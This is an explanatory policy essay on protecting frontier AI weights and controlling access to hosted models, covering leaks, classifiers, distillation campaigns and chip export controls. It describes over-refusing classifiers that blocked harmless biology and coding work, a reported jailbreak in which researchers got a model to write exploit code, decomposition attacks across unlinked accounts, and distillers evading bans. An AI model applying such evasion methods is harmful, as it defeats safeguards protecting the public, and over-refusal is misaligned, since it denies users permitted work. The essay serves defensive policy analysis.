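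Under the draft, a developer would keep the most sensitive weights in an isolated enclave inside a single building. The connections out of the enclave would be physically too slow to carry the weights away, even if every other defence failed. To move the weights to another site, staff would have to carry them on an encrypted drive. The weights would then share some useful properties with a drum of chemicals, such as a known location and a slow, visible way out. These restrictions could be a considerable burden. Thiergart and colleagues accept that developers may be unable to train a model across several distant sites under this rule, and Thiergart asked in her talk whether a developer could keep serving outside users at SL5 at all.

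Slow connections also do not protect the ideas behind a model. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), training methods and design knowledge are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and someone can pass on part of them in a short conversation. A rival with enough chips could use these ideas to train a similar model. Someone without those chips gains much less from the ideas than from the weights, which is a good reason to protect the weights first.

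How much security is enough depends partly on whom a government wants to stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for keeping the weights of the most advanced models from terrorists and small hostile states, and treats this as one part of nonproliferation, alongside tracking chips. SL3 may not be enough for that purpose, even though RAND puts well-resourced terrorist groups among the attackers it should stop, because a more capable thief could steal the weights and then publish or lose them.

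### The leak of the NSA's hacking tools

A leak of American hacking tools shows how this can happen. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA), whose security was presumably far better than most companies'. In March 2017 Microsoft issued a fix for a flaw in Windows that one of the tools exploited, and a month later the group published that tool.

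On May 12, 2017, ransomware called WannaCry used the tool to spread from machine to machine. It infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to figures RAND cites, and disrupted hospitals across England. In June, a more destructive program called NotPetya used the same tool, among other methods, and caused more than $10 billion in damage. The American and British governments blamed WannaCry on North Korea and NotPetya on Russia, two countries that had not needed to break into the NSA to get the tool.

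Removing the published files would have achieved little by then, since anybody who wanted them already had them. Microsoft's fix blocked WannaCry's method of spreading, but many organisations had not installed it in the two months available. Microsoft also took the unusual step of issuing a fix for old versions of Windows that it no longer supported. A researcher slowed WannaCry further when he found that registering a particular web address made most copies of it stop.

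Fixing one flaw made that tool much less useful. A leaked AI model that could find new flaws would be harder to defend against, because no single fix would disable it. The developer would still have the original, though, and could use it to find out what the thief's copy can do. It could run the model on widely used software, report the flaws it finds, and try to get them fixed before the thief can exploit them. If the model gave useful help with pathogens, the developer could warn companies that make DNA to order, so they could screen certain orders more closely. All of this depends on the developer knowing about the leak and admitting it quickly.

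### Recall and takedown requests

When a physical good goes missing, police can seize it, and nobody else can use what they recover. The good may also deteriorate over time. Iraq's sarin in the 1980s was so impure that much of it lost its strength within weeks or months, and half of any stock of tritium, a gas used in many nuclear warheads, decays in about twelve years. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, but using it in a weapon depletes the supply. A leaked file does not decay or run out with use, and seizing one copy does not remove the others.

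The developer can ask websites to remove their copies of the weights. Hosting companies have a reason to agree, because under American copyright law they can usually avoid liability for material they remove promptly after a complaint. It is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights, since a computer produced the numbers, but a large website will often remove the files rather than argue.

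On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the files to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to each other, so there was no central copy to delete. Meta asked sites such as GitHub to remove material connected with the leak, but people kept sharing the files. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest version on ordinary laptops. In July, Meta published LLaMA's successor for almost anyone to download, which left little reason to keep trying to remove the old copies.

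RAND counts LLaMA as a case in which one of the most capable models of its time "was irreversibly leaked", and says there is arguably a second, the Mistral model that a customer's employee released in 2024. No serious harm from the LLaMA leak has come to light, probably more because the model could do so little than because of Meta's efforts to contain it. The leak came from a release to approved researchers, the kind of release in which the number of holders grows fastest.

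A more recent leak involved code instead of weights. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in a routine update to Claude Code, its programming tool. The file led to nearly 2,000 source files containing 500,000 lines of code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), and people copied them across GitHub within hours. Anthropic blamed human error and promised measures to prevent a repeat. It had made a similar mistake in February 2025 (Fortune, 2026). heise online's *Claude Code Leak* points out that the leaked code was the software around the models and did not reveal how the models themselves work.

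Anthropic's takedown request was fast but far too broad. Anthropic told GitHub that most copies in a network of repositories infringed as much as the original did, so GitHub disabled the whole network of more than 8,100, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. Many of these were legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had deliberately made public. Within hours, the company narrowed its request to one repository and 96 copies, according to the legal analysis *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*. Meanwhile, other programmers had produced a rewritten version called Claw-Code. Its makers say it contains none of Anthropic's code, but no court has tested whether it infringes.

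Takedowns still have some value because they make a file harder for casual users to find and signal to law-abiding companies that they should not build on it. They may work better for larger models. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) observes that people are more likely to run large or heavily used models in commercial data centres, where there is a company to receive a legal request. A small model on a private laptop has no such intermediary. But someone who wants to misuse a model needs only one copy, so removing 99 copies out of 100 may not affect that person at all.

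### Stolen credentials and stolen weights

In October 2026 criminals broke into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. The company discovered the breach on October 6. On October 24 intruders reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider (Greig, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, 2026). On November 9 Fireworks said that for some accounts the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (quoted in Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026).

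*警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026), says the incomplete models included weights. It adds that Fireworks had first announced finding no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. The company therefore took about a month to learn that this was wrong. Anyone relying on the first notice would have lost that month, when a file could spread widely. The reports do not identify the models or describe any copies in circulation.

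Fireworks cancelled passwords and other credentials that the intruders might have used. This is a real recall, because the company's computers will no longer accept a cancelled password, no matter how many people have a copy. Weights can't be recalled this way because they run on any suitable computer without the developer's permission. Some chipmakers and researchers are trying to change this by encrypting weights so that only approved chips can read them. A thief who took only the encrypted file couldn't use it, but the protection would end if anybody obtained an unencrypted copy.

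Prosecution also comes after the loss. Thiergart's example of poor security was an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about its chips. American prosecutors charged the engineer, Linwei Ding, in March 2024 and said he had started copying files in May 2022. Prosecution may deter other employees, but it does little to stop an anonymous poster or a foreign intelligence service.

### Running a stolen model

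Critics of strict security reply that a thief with the weights still needs chips, skill and upkeep, and that the model will soon be out of date. This argument has some merit. A one-terabyte model would barely fit in the memory of a server with eight chips of 141 gigabytes each, and such a server costs far more than most people can afford. The thief also needs software that matches the model's design and would get none of the fixes and new tools that a provider gives its customers.

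These costs matter most to a thief who wants to run a business, because serving millions of customers takes a data centre, which has an address, suppliers and electricity bills. A small group that wants help with one project can rent a server for a few tens of dollars an hour and manage without updates. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but RAND put the cost of running a leading model in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about $5 for 750,000 words.

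Using stolen weights takes less skill than it used to. Users of open-weight models have written free software for running many kinds of model, and RAND considers a model's design harder to keep secret than its weights. A thief might still need an experienced engineer to get an unfamiliar model working. But once that engineer publishes working software, other people with the weights need much less skill, as happened with LLaMA.

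How quickly a stolen model loses value depends on its use. A business loses interest once a better model is available, and a model used for hacking becomes less effective as defenders fix the flaws it can find, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon stays dangerous. The need for chips is also least likely to stop the thief most likely to succeed, because a state that can defeat SL4 security almost certainly has them already.

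So the objection is a good argument against treating every leak as a catastrophe, and it supports spending less on protecting models whose main value is commercial. It does not apply well to a model that could give a small group serious help with a biological weapon.

### Deliberate release

A developer that publishes its weights creates the same permanent copies as a thief who publishes them, but the two cases call for different policies.

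A developer that releases a model deliberately chooses the version and the date. It can test the model first, warn people who may need to prepare, and decide not to publish if the results are bad. Researchers and defenders get the file at the same time as everybody else. A thief may take an unreleased model, or an internal version without the usual safeguards, and may tell nobody, in which case defenders do not know what they face. Developers can guard against theft with security, but they have to address the risks of deliberate release when they decide whether to publish, because guarding particular copies is pointless once the public has the file.

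NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open-weight models, but it did not rule out later restrictions. It weighed the risk that open weights add, beyond the risk from closed models and other existing technology, against benefits such as wider research and the ability to use a model without sharing private data. That comparison is sensible for a model whose developer wants to publish it, but it would not justify weak security at a company that has decided not to publish.

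Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. A developer that plans to release its weights, or expects them to be stolen, therefore has reason to keep the most dangerous knowledge out of the model.

### Filtering the training data

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge collection of text. Developers usually add safeguards afterwards by training the model to refuse certain requests, which leaves the knowledge in the model. In pre-training data filtering, developers instead remove dangerous text before training begins.

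In August 2025 O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, using automated filters to remove text about biological threats from the training data. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the removed subject and did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training.

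Anthropic reported a smaller effect in the same month. Its filter reduced a model's above-chance score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by 33 per cent, with little loss on harmless tasks. OpenAI also filtered some of this material from the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released that August.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, which did less damage to related knowledge they wanted to keep. The method also worked better on larger models. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

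These results are encouraging because a stolen copy of a filtered model is still filtered, as is any copy the thief shares. But the models in these experiments were far smaller than the leading ones, which might work out some of the missing knowledge from what remains. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when it was included in the prompt, so a user who finds the right papers or connects the model to a search engine can undo part of the benefit. A government with a large data centre would also have the computing power to train a stolen model on much more than 300 million tokens of text.

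Filtering training data works better for some dangers than others. Detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more harmful appears in a fairly small number of texts, and most users would not miss it. Hacking knowledge is harder to separate, because much of what an attacker needs to know is also needed to repair software. Removing it would make the models worse at software work, which is one of the main reasons people buy them.

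Some virologists need what the filter removes. A developer could train a second, unfiltered version for them, keep it at one secure site, and let vetted researchers use it without receiving the weights. Training would cost more, but only one party would hold the most dangerous weights.

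## Controlling who uses a hosted model and what it produces

A developer that keeps its most dangerous weights at one secure site still has to decide who may use the model and for what. It has an advantage over a chemical supplier, which can investigate a buyer before shipping a drum but then depends on the buyer's honesty and occasional inspections. The provider of a hosted model processes every request and can quickly change the safeguards if they prove too weak.

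### Shevlane's case for structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) made the original argument for using this advantage. AI researchers were then debating which models and code to publish. Shevlane thought this left out half the options, because a model is a tool as well as a piece of information. A developer can let people use the model in limited ways without giving them the file.

Shevlane argues that publishing only part of the information about a dual-use technology rarely works, because no amount of it permits the good uses while ruling out the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the code that produces text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for any purpose.

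Shevlane's alternative combines two kinds of controls. Use controls govern who may use a model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from retraining or imitating the model to escape the use controls. In an early case, OpenAI required outside developers to get approval to use GPT-3. It allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest individually. Shevlane also suggested a quota on queries so that nobody could collect enough answers to train an imitation. Developers now use most of these methods on far more capable models.

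### Identity and location

An export licence names the recipient, and officials can visit the recipient's address. A model provider may know only a user's email address, payment card and IP address, and the user can fake or borrow all of them.

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how commercial proxy services get around this restriction by opening accounts in bulk, reselling the access, and replacing each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A location check therefore mostly keeps out people who make little effort to evade it.

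Document checks are a stricter control. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that Anthropic asks for a government ID and a live selfie before it unlocks certain features. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company's systems can also require verification when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. Most customers never face the check, so the burden stays low.

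But an ID shows only who opened an account, not who is using it. In one case Anthropic describes, criminals stole a company's API key, the string of characters that lets a program use an account, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. The nearest physical equivalent is a front company that orders chemicals for somebody else, but a front company needs a delivery address. Ordinary account checks also don't establish nationality, so Anthropic had to switch off two models for everyone under the June 2026 order.

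### Project Glasswing and the access tiers

Vetting a small number of known organisations is more reliable, and of these controls it is the most like an individual export licence. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and says more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access.

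By early June the programme had grown to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect over 100 million people. Export officials mainly consider whether a buyer might misuse the goods, but Anthropic also considered where access would prevent the most harm. This makes sense when attackers can no longer use a flaw once a defender has found it. OpenAI was meanwhile vetting security researchers for access to a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards.

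In October 2026 Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Its *Cyber Verification Program* lists the factors Anthropic considers: who the applicant is, what work it does, whom the work is ultimately for, whether somebody could divert the capability, and whether a government could compel access. An export licensing officer would recognise nearly all of these. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, and the US government helps review each new organisation that applies for the highest.

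The programme also has something like a re-export rule. An approved security firm needs separate permission before using the model for customers. Its own staff must operate the model, and customers may receive only finished work, such as a report or repaired code. Anthropic has not yet started reviewing applications for products that customers would run themselves.

Someone can still steal a trusted user's access, so Anthropic is requiring a stronger form of sign-in for the lowest tier by December 15, 2026. Until then, that tier's API keys expire every seven days. Unlike a stolen drum of chemicals, which stays effective until somebody uses it, a stolen key stops working within a week.

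### Fable 5's deliberate false alarms

Vetting cannot cover the millions of people who use a general-purpose model, so a provider also has to judge their requests by content. It can do this with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check what a user asks and what the main model writes. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. A flagged request went to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

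Many of the flagged requests were harmless, and Anthropic knew they would be. A classifier cannot perfectly separate harmless requests from harmful ones, so its designers have to choose which mistakes they prefer. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block requests that were probably innocent but had a small chance of being harmful, and made this "safety margin" larger than at any earlier launch. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a trick that slightly weakens the classifier will let through requests from the margin before anything dangerous.

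In biology the margin covered almost the whole subject, because intent is so hard to judge from a request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A drug company and a poisoner might ask about those toxins in identical words.

In independent tests, the safeguards cut Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93 per cent to 56 per cent and its rank from second to 94th, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The classifiers also made the model harder to study, because outsiders could no longer tell how much of a low score was due to the model itself. Falling back to a weaker model reduced the effect on ordinary work. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, 17.6 per cent of the diverted tasks succeeded, against 22.8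 per cent of those Fable 5 handled itself, though the two sets may have differed in difficulty.

Anthropic could at least correct the mistakes quickly. In August it retrained the biology classifier, which cut fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its own tests, mainly on everyday health and school questions. Professional biology research still went to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the next version, Fable 5.1, had about 60 per cent fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity classifiers in the company's programming tool. Part of that improvement came from a policy change that let the public use the model to find software flaws, though not to write exploits (code that takes advantage of them). The Wassenaar members took four years to exempt similar defensive work from their controls on intrusion software.

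### The dispute over the reported jailbreak

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. They found none in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. A report by Amazon researchers, who got past some of the safeguards, set off the June order. Fable 5 then identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

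Anthropic did not deny any of this but argued that it mattered little. When it gave the same problems to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had reached only the safety margin, where the blocked work is routine and defensive.

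That is good evidence about the examples in the report but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, and it came from a company that wanted its product back on sale. Testers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tried both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Although Anthropic considered the behaviour low-risk, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure doesn't cover other jailbreaks. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so customers face more interruptions.

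Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can learn it. The scale should make arguments about the next case more orderly, but it won't settle them all. The first score applies the incremental-risk standard, and officials who care whether a model has a dangerous ability at all, whatever other models can do, will object to it.

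### What 99 per cent detection means

Even a very good classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful. Its classifier catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others.

true flags = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false flags = 9,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000

| | Flagged | Let through |
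|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless requests | about 50,000 | about 9,950,000 |

Although the classifier is working as designed, only about one flag in 500 is correct, and one harmful request still gets an answer. Harmless requests are 100,000 times as common as harmful ones, so even a small error rate on them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

How much false alarms matter depends on how the provider handles flagged requests. If flagged requests go to a weaker model, 50,000 of them get a somewhat worse answer, which most customers could accept. If employees spend five minutes reading each one, they need about 4,200 hours to find the 99 real cases. Closing every flagged account would be unreasonable, because almost all the flagged requests are harmless.

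A second classifier could check the flagged requests. With the same error rates, it would reduce the false flags to about 250 and confirm 98 of the harmful requests, but only if its errors were independent of the first's. In practice, both tend to misclassify the same ambiguous requests.

The figures also depend on each attacker asking only once. Someone who makes 100 separate attempts against a classifier that detects 99 per cent of them has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^100). If the provider closes the account after three flags, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. The attacker then has to open another account, which identity checks make harder. But an innocent customer who sends 1,000 requests can expect about five false flags, so a simple three-flag rule would probably close that account as well.

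### Usage patterns and withdrawal of access

A provider therefore has to look at what an account does over time as well as count flags. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks in April 2026, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic found that the studio's instructions looked like ordinary role-play and that no single exchange revealed the deception, which was obvious only from the operation as a whole. Similarly, a chemical inspector's mass balance can reveal a problem in the total even when each invoice looks fine.

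A model provider's job is in some respects easier than an inspector's. An inspector visits every few years and relies on the company's own paperwork, while a provider can keep a complete record of its own. Anthropic began requiring that traffic be stored for 30 days for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

A provider that finds a user abusing its model can cut off access immediately. The user keeps the answers already received, just as a buyer keeps the chemicals already delivered when a government revokes an export licence. But because a model gives answers one at a time rather than in bulk like a chemical shipment, cutting off access early can interrupt a project before it is complete. A provider can also remove one ability for all users by changing a classifier.

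Withdrawing access works badly against someone with spare accounts. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second set. A careful provider can protect its own model, but an abuser will look for the least careful provider whose model is good enough. Engineers at Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, tried to copy Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities and gave up because of its safeguards. They switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker protection.

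### Split tasks and answers passed on

Some harmful projects consist entirely of steps that ordinary users also request. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) studies attackers who submit such steps separately and combine the answers. Its test set has 91 tasks, which break down into 365 operations, and 11,393 harmless requests for those operations. A provider that refused all the operations would also refuse thousands of legitimate requests.

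If one account makes all the requests, the provider may notice the combination. An attacker can avoid this by spreading the requests over accounts that the provider cannot connect. The provider could pool requests from different accounts, but it would then sometimes mistake unrelated people's requests for a single plot.

Whether any defence works depends on what honest customers request. If they tend to repeat the same groups of requests, as an established security firm might, a group that nobody has requested before is suspicious. But if honest requests also arrive in new and unrecognisable groups, the provider cannot treat the attacker differently, and stronger protection necessarily blocks more honest work. Verified accounts can help by giving more of the honest customers a history.

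A provider also loses control of an answer after delivering it. An approved researcher can forward a document to anyone, including people who never passed an identity check. This resembles diverting a chemical, except that the researcher still has the document. The provider's remaining advantage is that it chose what the answer contained. An answer about one flaw in one program is less useful to pass on than the model, which could find other flaws.

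### The distillation campaigns

However, someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model on them, a practice called distillation. OpenAI had been drawing attention to it since early 2025. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. That month Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September Anthropic attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. The table gives the figures from both Anthropic disclosures, which do not include a total for every company.

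| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June–July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
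| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 a day per account, which a busy automated customer could easily reach. The kind of quota Shevlane suggested limits each account's use but not the number of accounts.

The totals measure unauthorised use better than copying, because not every exchange became training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Both also saved exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for some of its ordinary engineering.

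The American government made broader accusations in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) and the FBI (2026). It names six companies, calls distillation the core of their development strategy, and says their targets included models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. Some of its details are inaccurate. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but both came out later that year.

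### How much ability distillation transfers

The agencies infer the importance of distillation largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the answers but not how much they gained from them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI industry. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits DeepSeek's progress to better memory management and synthetic data, which is computer-generated training text. This explanation overlaps with distillation, because another model's answers are a form of synthetic data.

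In one experiment, training a small model on the reasoning of commercial models helped much more on one set of maths problems than on another. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on answers from three commercial models, including the steps of their reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the small model's score rose from under 1 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent after training on the questions and final answers alone. On MATH, a set of harder problems, it scored 11 per cent after training on final answers alone and between 12 and 16 per cent after training on the full reasoning.

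Much of the large gain on GSM8K may have come from teaching the model to use abilities it already had, since Meta has reported a score of about 78 per cent for its own instruction-tuned version of the same small model. A large company with a strong model and millions of examples could get more out of distillation than this experiment did. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It says it also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects. Anthropic published no figures with these claims and has a commercial interest in them.

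If the finding is right, blocking dangerous questions does not stop a distiller from acquiring dangerous abilities, because the distilled model still learns general reasoning. It also lacks the provider's safeguards, which are part of the hosted service. If the distiller publishes the new weights, they cannot be recalled any more than stolen originals could, although they reproduce less of the original model.

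Providers can try to make their models' answers less useful for training other models. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine such defences on three benchmarks, and only one of the 27 combinations helped much. Removing the model's written reasoning cut the effectiveness of distillation on a maths benchmark to 46 per cent of its undefended level. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) had more success by letting the model reason normally, then rewriting the reasoning to make it less useful for training. Anthropic now shows summaries instead of Claude's full reasoning, but several of the Chinese companies found ways to recover some of the original.

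Distillation takes many exchanges, which gives a provider time to notice it. A patient company with good proxies can probably still copy part of a publicly available model. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only vetted organisations could use.

### Privacy, unequal access and private judgement

All of these controls require the provider to watch its users. This can reveal more than a chemical supplier learns from a customer's purchases, because a model provider may learn what the customer is thinking about. One request that Moonshot forwarded came from a user whom Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military. The user wanted an analysis of surveillance footage of a particular person and believed that only Moonshot's model was handling it. Many people will approve of monitoring that catches such a request, but the same monitoring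 could expose a lawyer's case files or a patient's questions.

Anthropic says it deletes almost all of the stored data after 30 days and logs every time an employee looks at it. With Fable 5.1, it announced a system that keeps this data in the business customer's own cloud storage and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. This would satisfy a bank that does not want its documents on Anthropic's computers, but it would work less well if the customer is the abuser. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can have no data stored, even though Anthropic lists abuse of such arrangements among the ways that researchers tied to hostile states evade its controls.

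Trusted access also makes some defenders stronger than others. A security company without access may be unable to match a competitor that has it. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. At launch Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is closed to people on its free plan. Anthropic has offered some help, including $35 million in credits for groups that support volunteer software maintainers (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). The larger worry, for foreign governments, is relying on AI systems they do not control for their security. Chatham House warns America's allies against this, though it favours restricting which queries people can run and at what scale.

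Publishing the weights would end this inequality, but it would also remove every control described here. Shevlane adds that publication would not distribute power as widely as its supporters suppose, because it lets everyone use the model as they like but gives nobody a say in how others use it. He would rather have governments or independent bodies set the rules for access, and he suggested a shared repository where one body would decide on access to many developers' models. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that an independent body might be the best home for its cybersecurity work in the medium term. Developers still make most of these decisions, although the US government takes part in some.

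A developer can make such decisions badly or in secret. Fable 5 launched with safeguards on requests about building advanced language models, and users could not see when they applied. Researchers objected, and the company told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible. Yet the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which works only if the suspects do not find out. A customer whom the provider wrongly suspected would get worse answers and not know to complain. A company refused an American export licence is told why and can appeal within the Commerce Department, but no law gives a model's users the same protection.

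## Controlling chips and other physical inputs instead

Safeguards on a hosted model don't prevent misuse of a stolen or published copy, or of a rival model whose developer takes less care. A government can control the physical things people need to use the information, rather than the information itself. Training or running a model takes chips, and acting on its advice may take DNA, chemicals or a laboratory. These all have a physical location, so the older methods of control are more likely to work on them.

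### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al.) makes the best-known argument for controlling chips. It contrasts compute with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can easily share, and argues that compute has four useful properties.

- *Detectability.* Training an advanced model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of power.
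- *Excludability.* A chip is a physical object, so a supplier can keep it from somebody.
- *Quantifiability.* Officials can measure, report and verify computing power.
- *Concentration.* A few companies dominate several steps in making AI chips, including design and fabrication.

Chips have much the same properties as the thiodiglycol in Baltimore, except that a diverted chip survives use and keeps working for years. Its relative value falls as more computing power is sold. Epoch AI, a research group, found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months.

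Sastry and colleagues published their argument in February 2024. The evidence since then supports some of these properties better than others.

### Smuggled chips

Excludability has held up worst. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of computing power. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000.

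In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Fortune (2026) reported that the servers containing the chips allegedly went through a company in South-east Asia, and that nobody had accused Supermicro itself of wrongdoing. Fox News reported that, according to the indictment, the defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff, much as plutonium thieves might use dummy fuel assemblies.

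Physical goods also leave traces in trade records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The chemical weapons treaty body compares its members' declarations in the same way. The $3.2 billion gap could have innocent causes, since countries use different rules for recording where goods came from, but it is large for that explanation.

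Vetting does stop some buyers. In a second case that spring, prosecutors accused three people of trying to send servers to China through Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that Nvidia said the buyers had failed its checks and received no chips from it. The controls also seem to have made chips scarcer, despite so much smuggling. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described shortages, according to the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank.

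### Few suppliers, but changing policies

The supply of advanced chips is still highly concentrated. Hudson cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best.

Concentrated production makes a control possible, but a government must still be willing to impose it. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review to implement President Trump's decision to allow some chip sales to China. IFP (2026) estimated that the change could permit exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power that China could manufacture itself that year. Exporters must certify,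 among other things, that their customers in China will screen users and keep the chips from military use. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) called the policy unenforceable.

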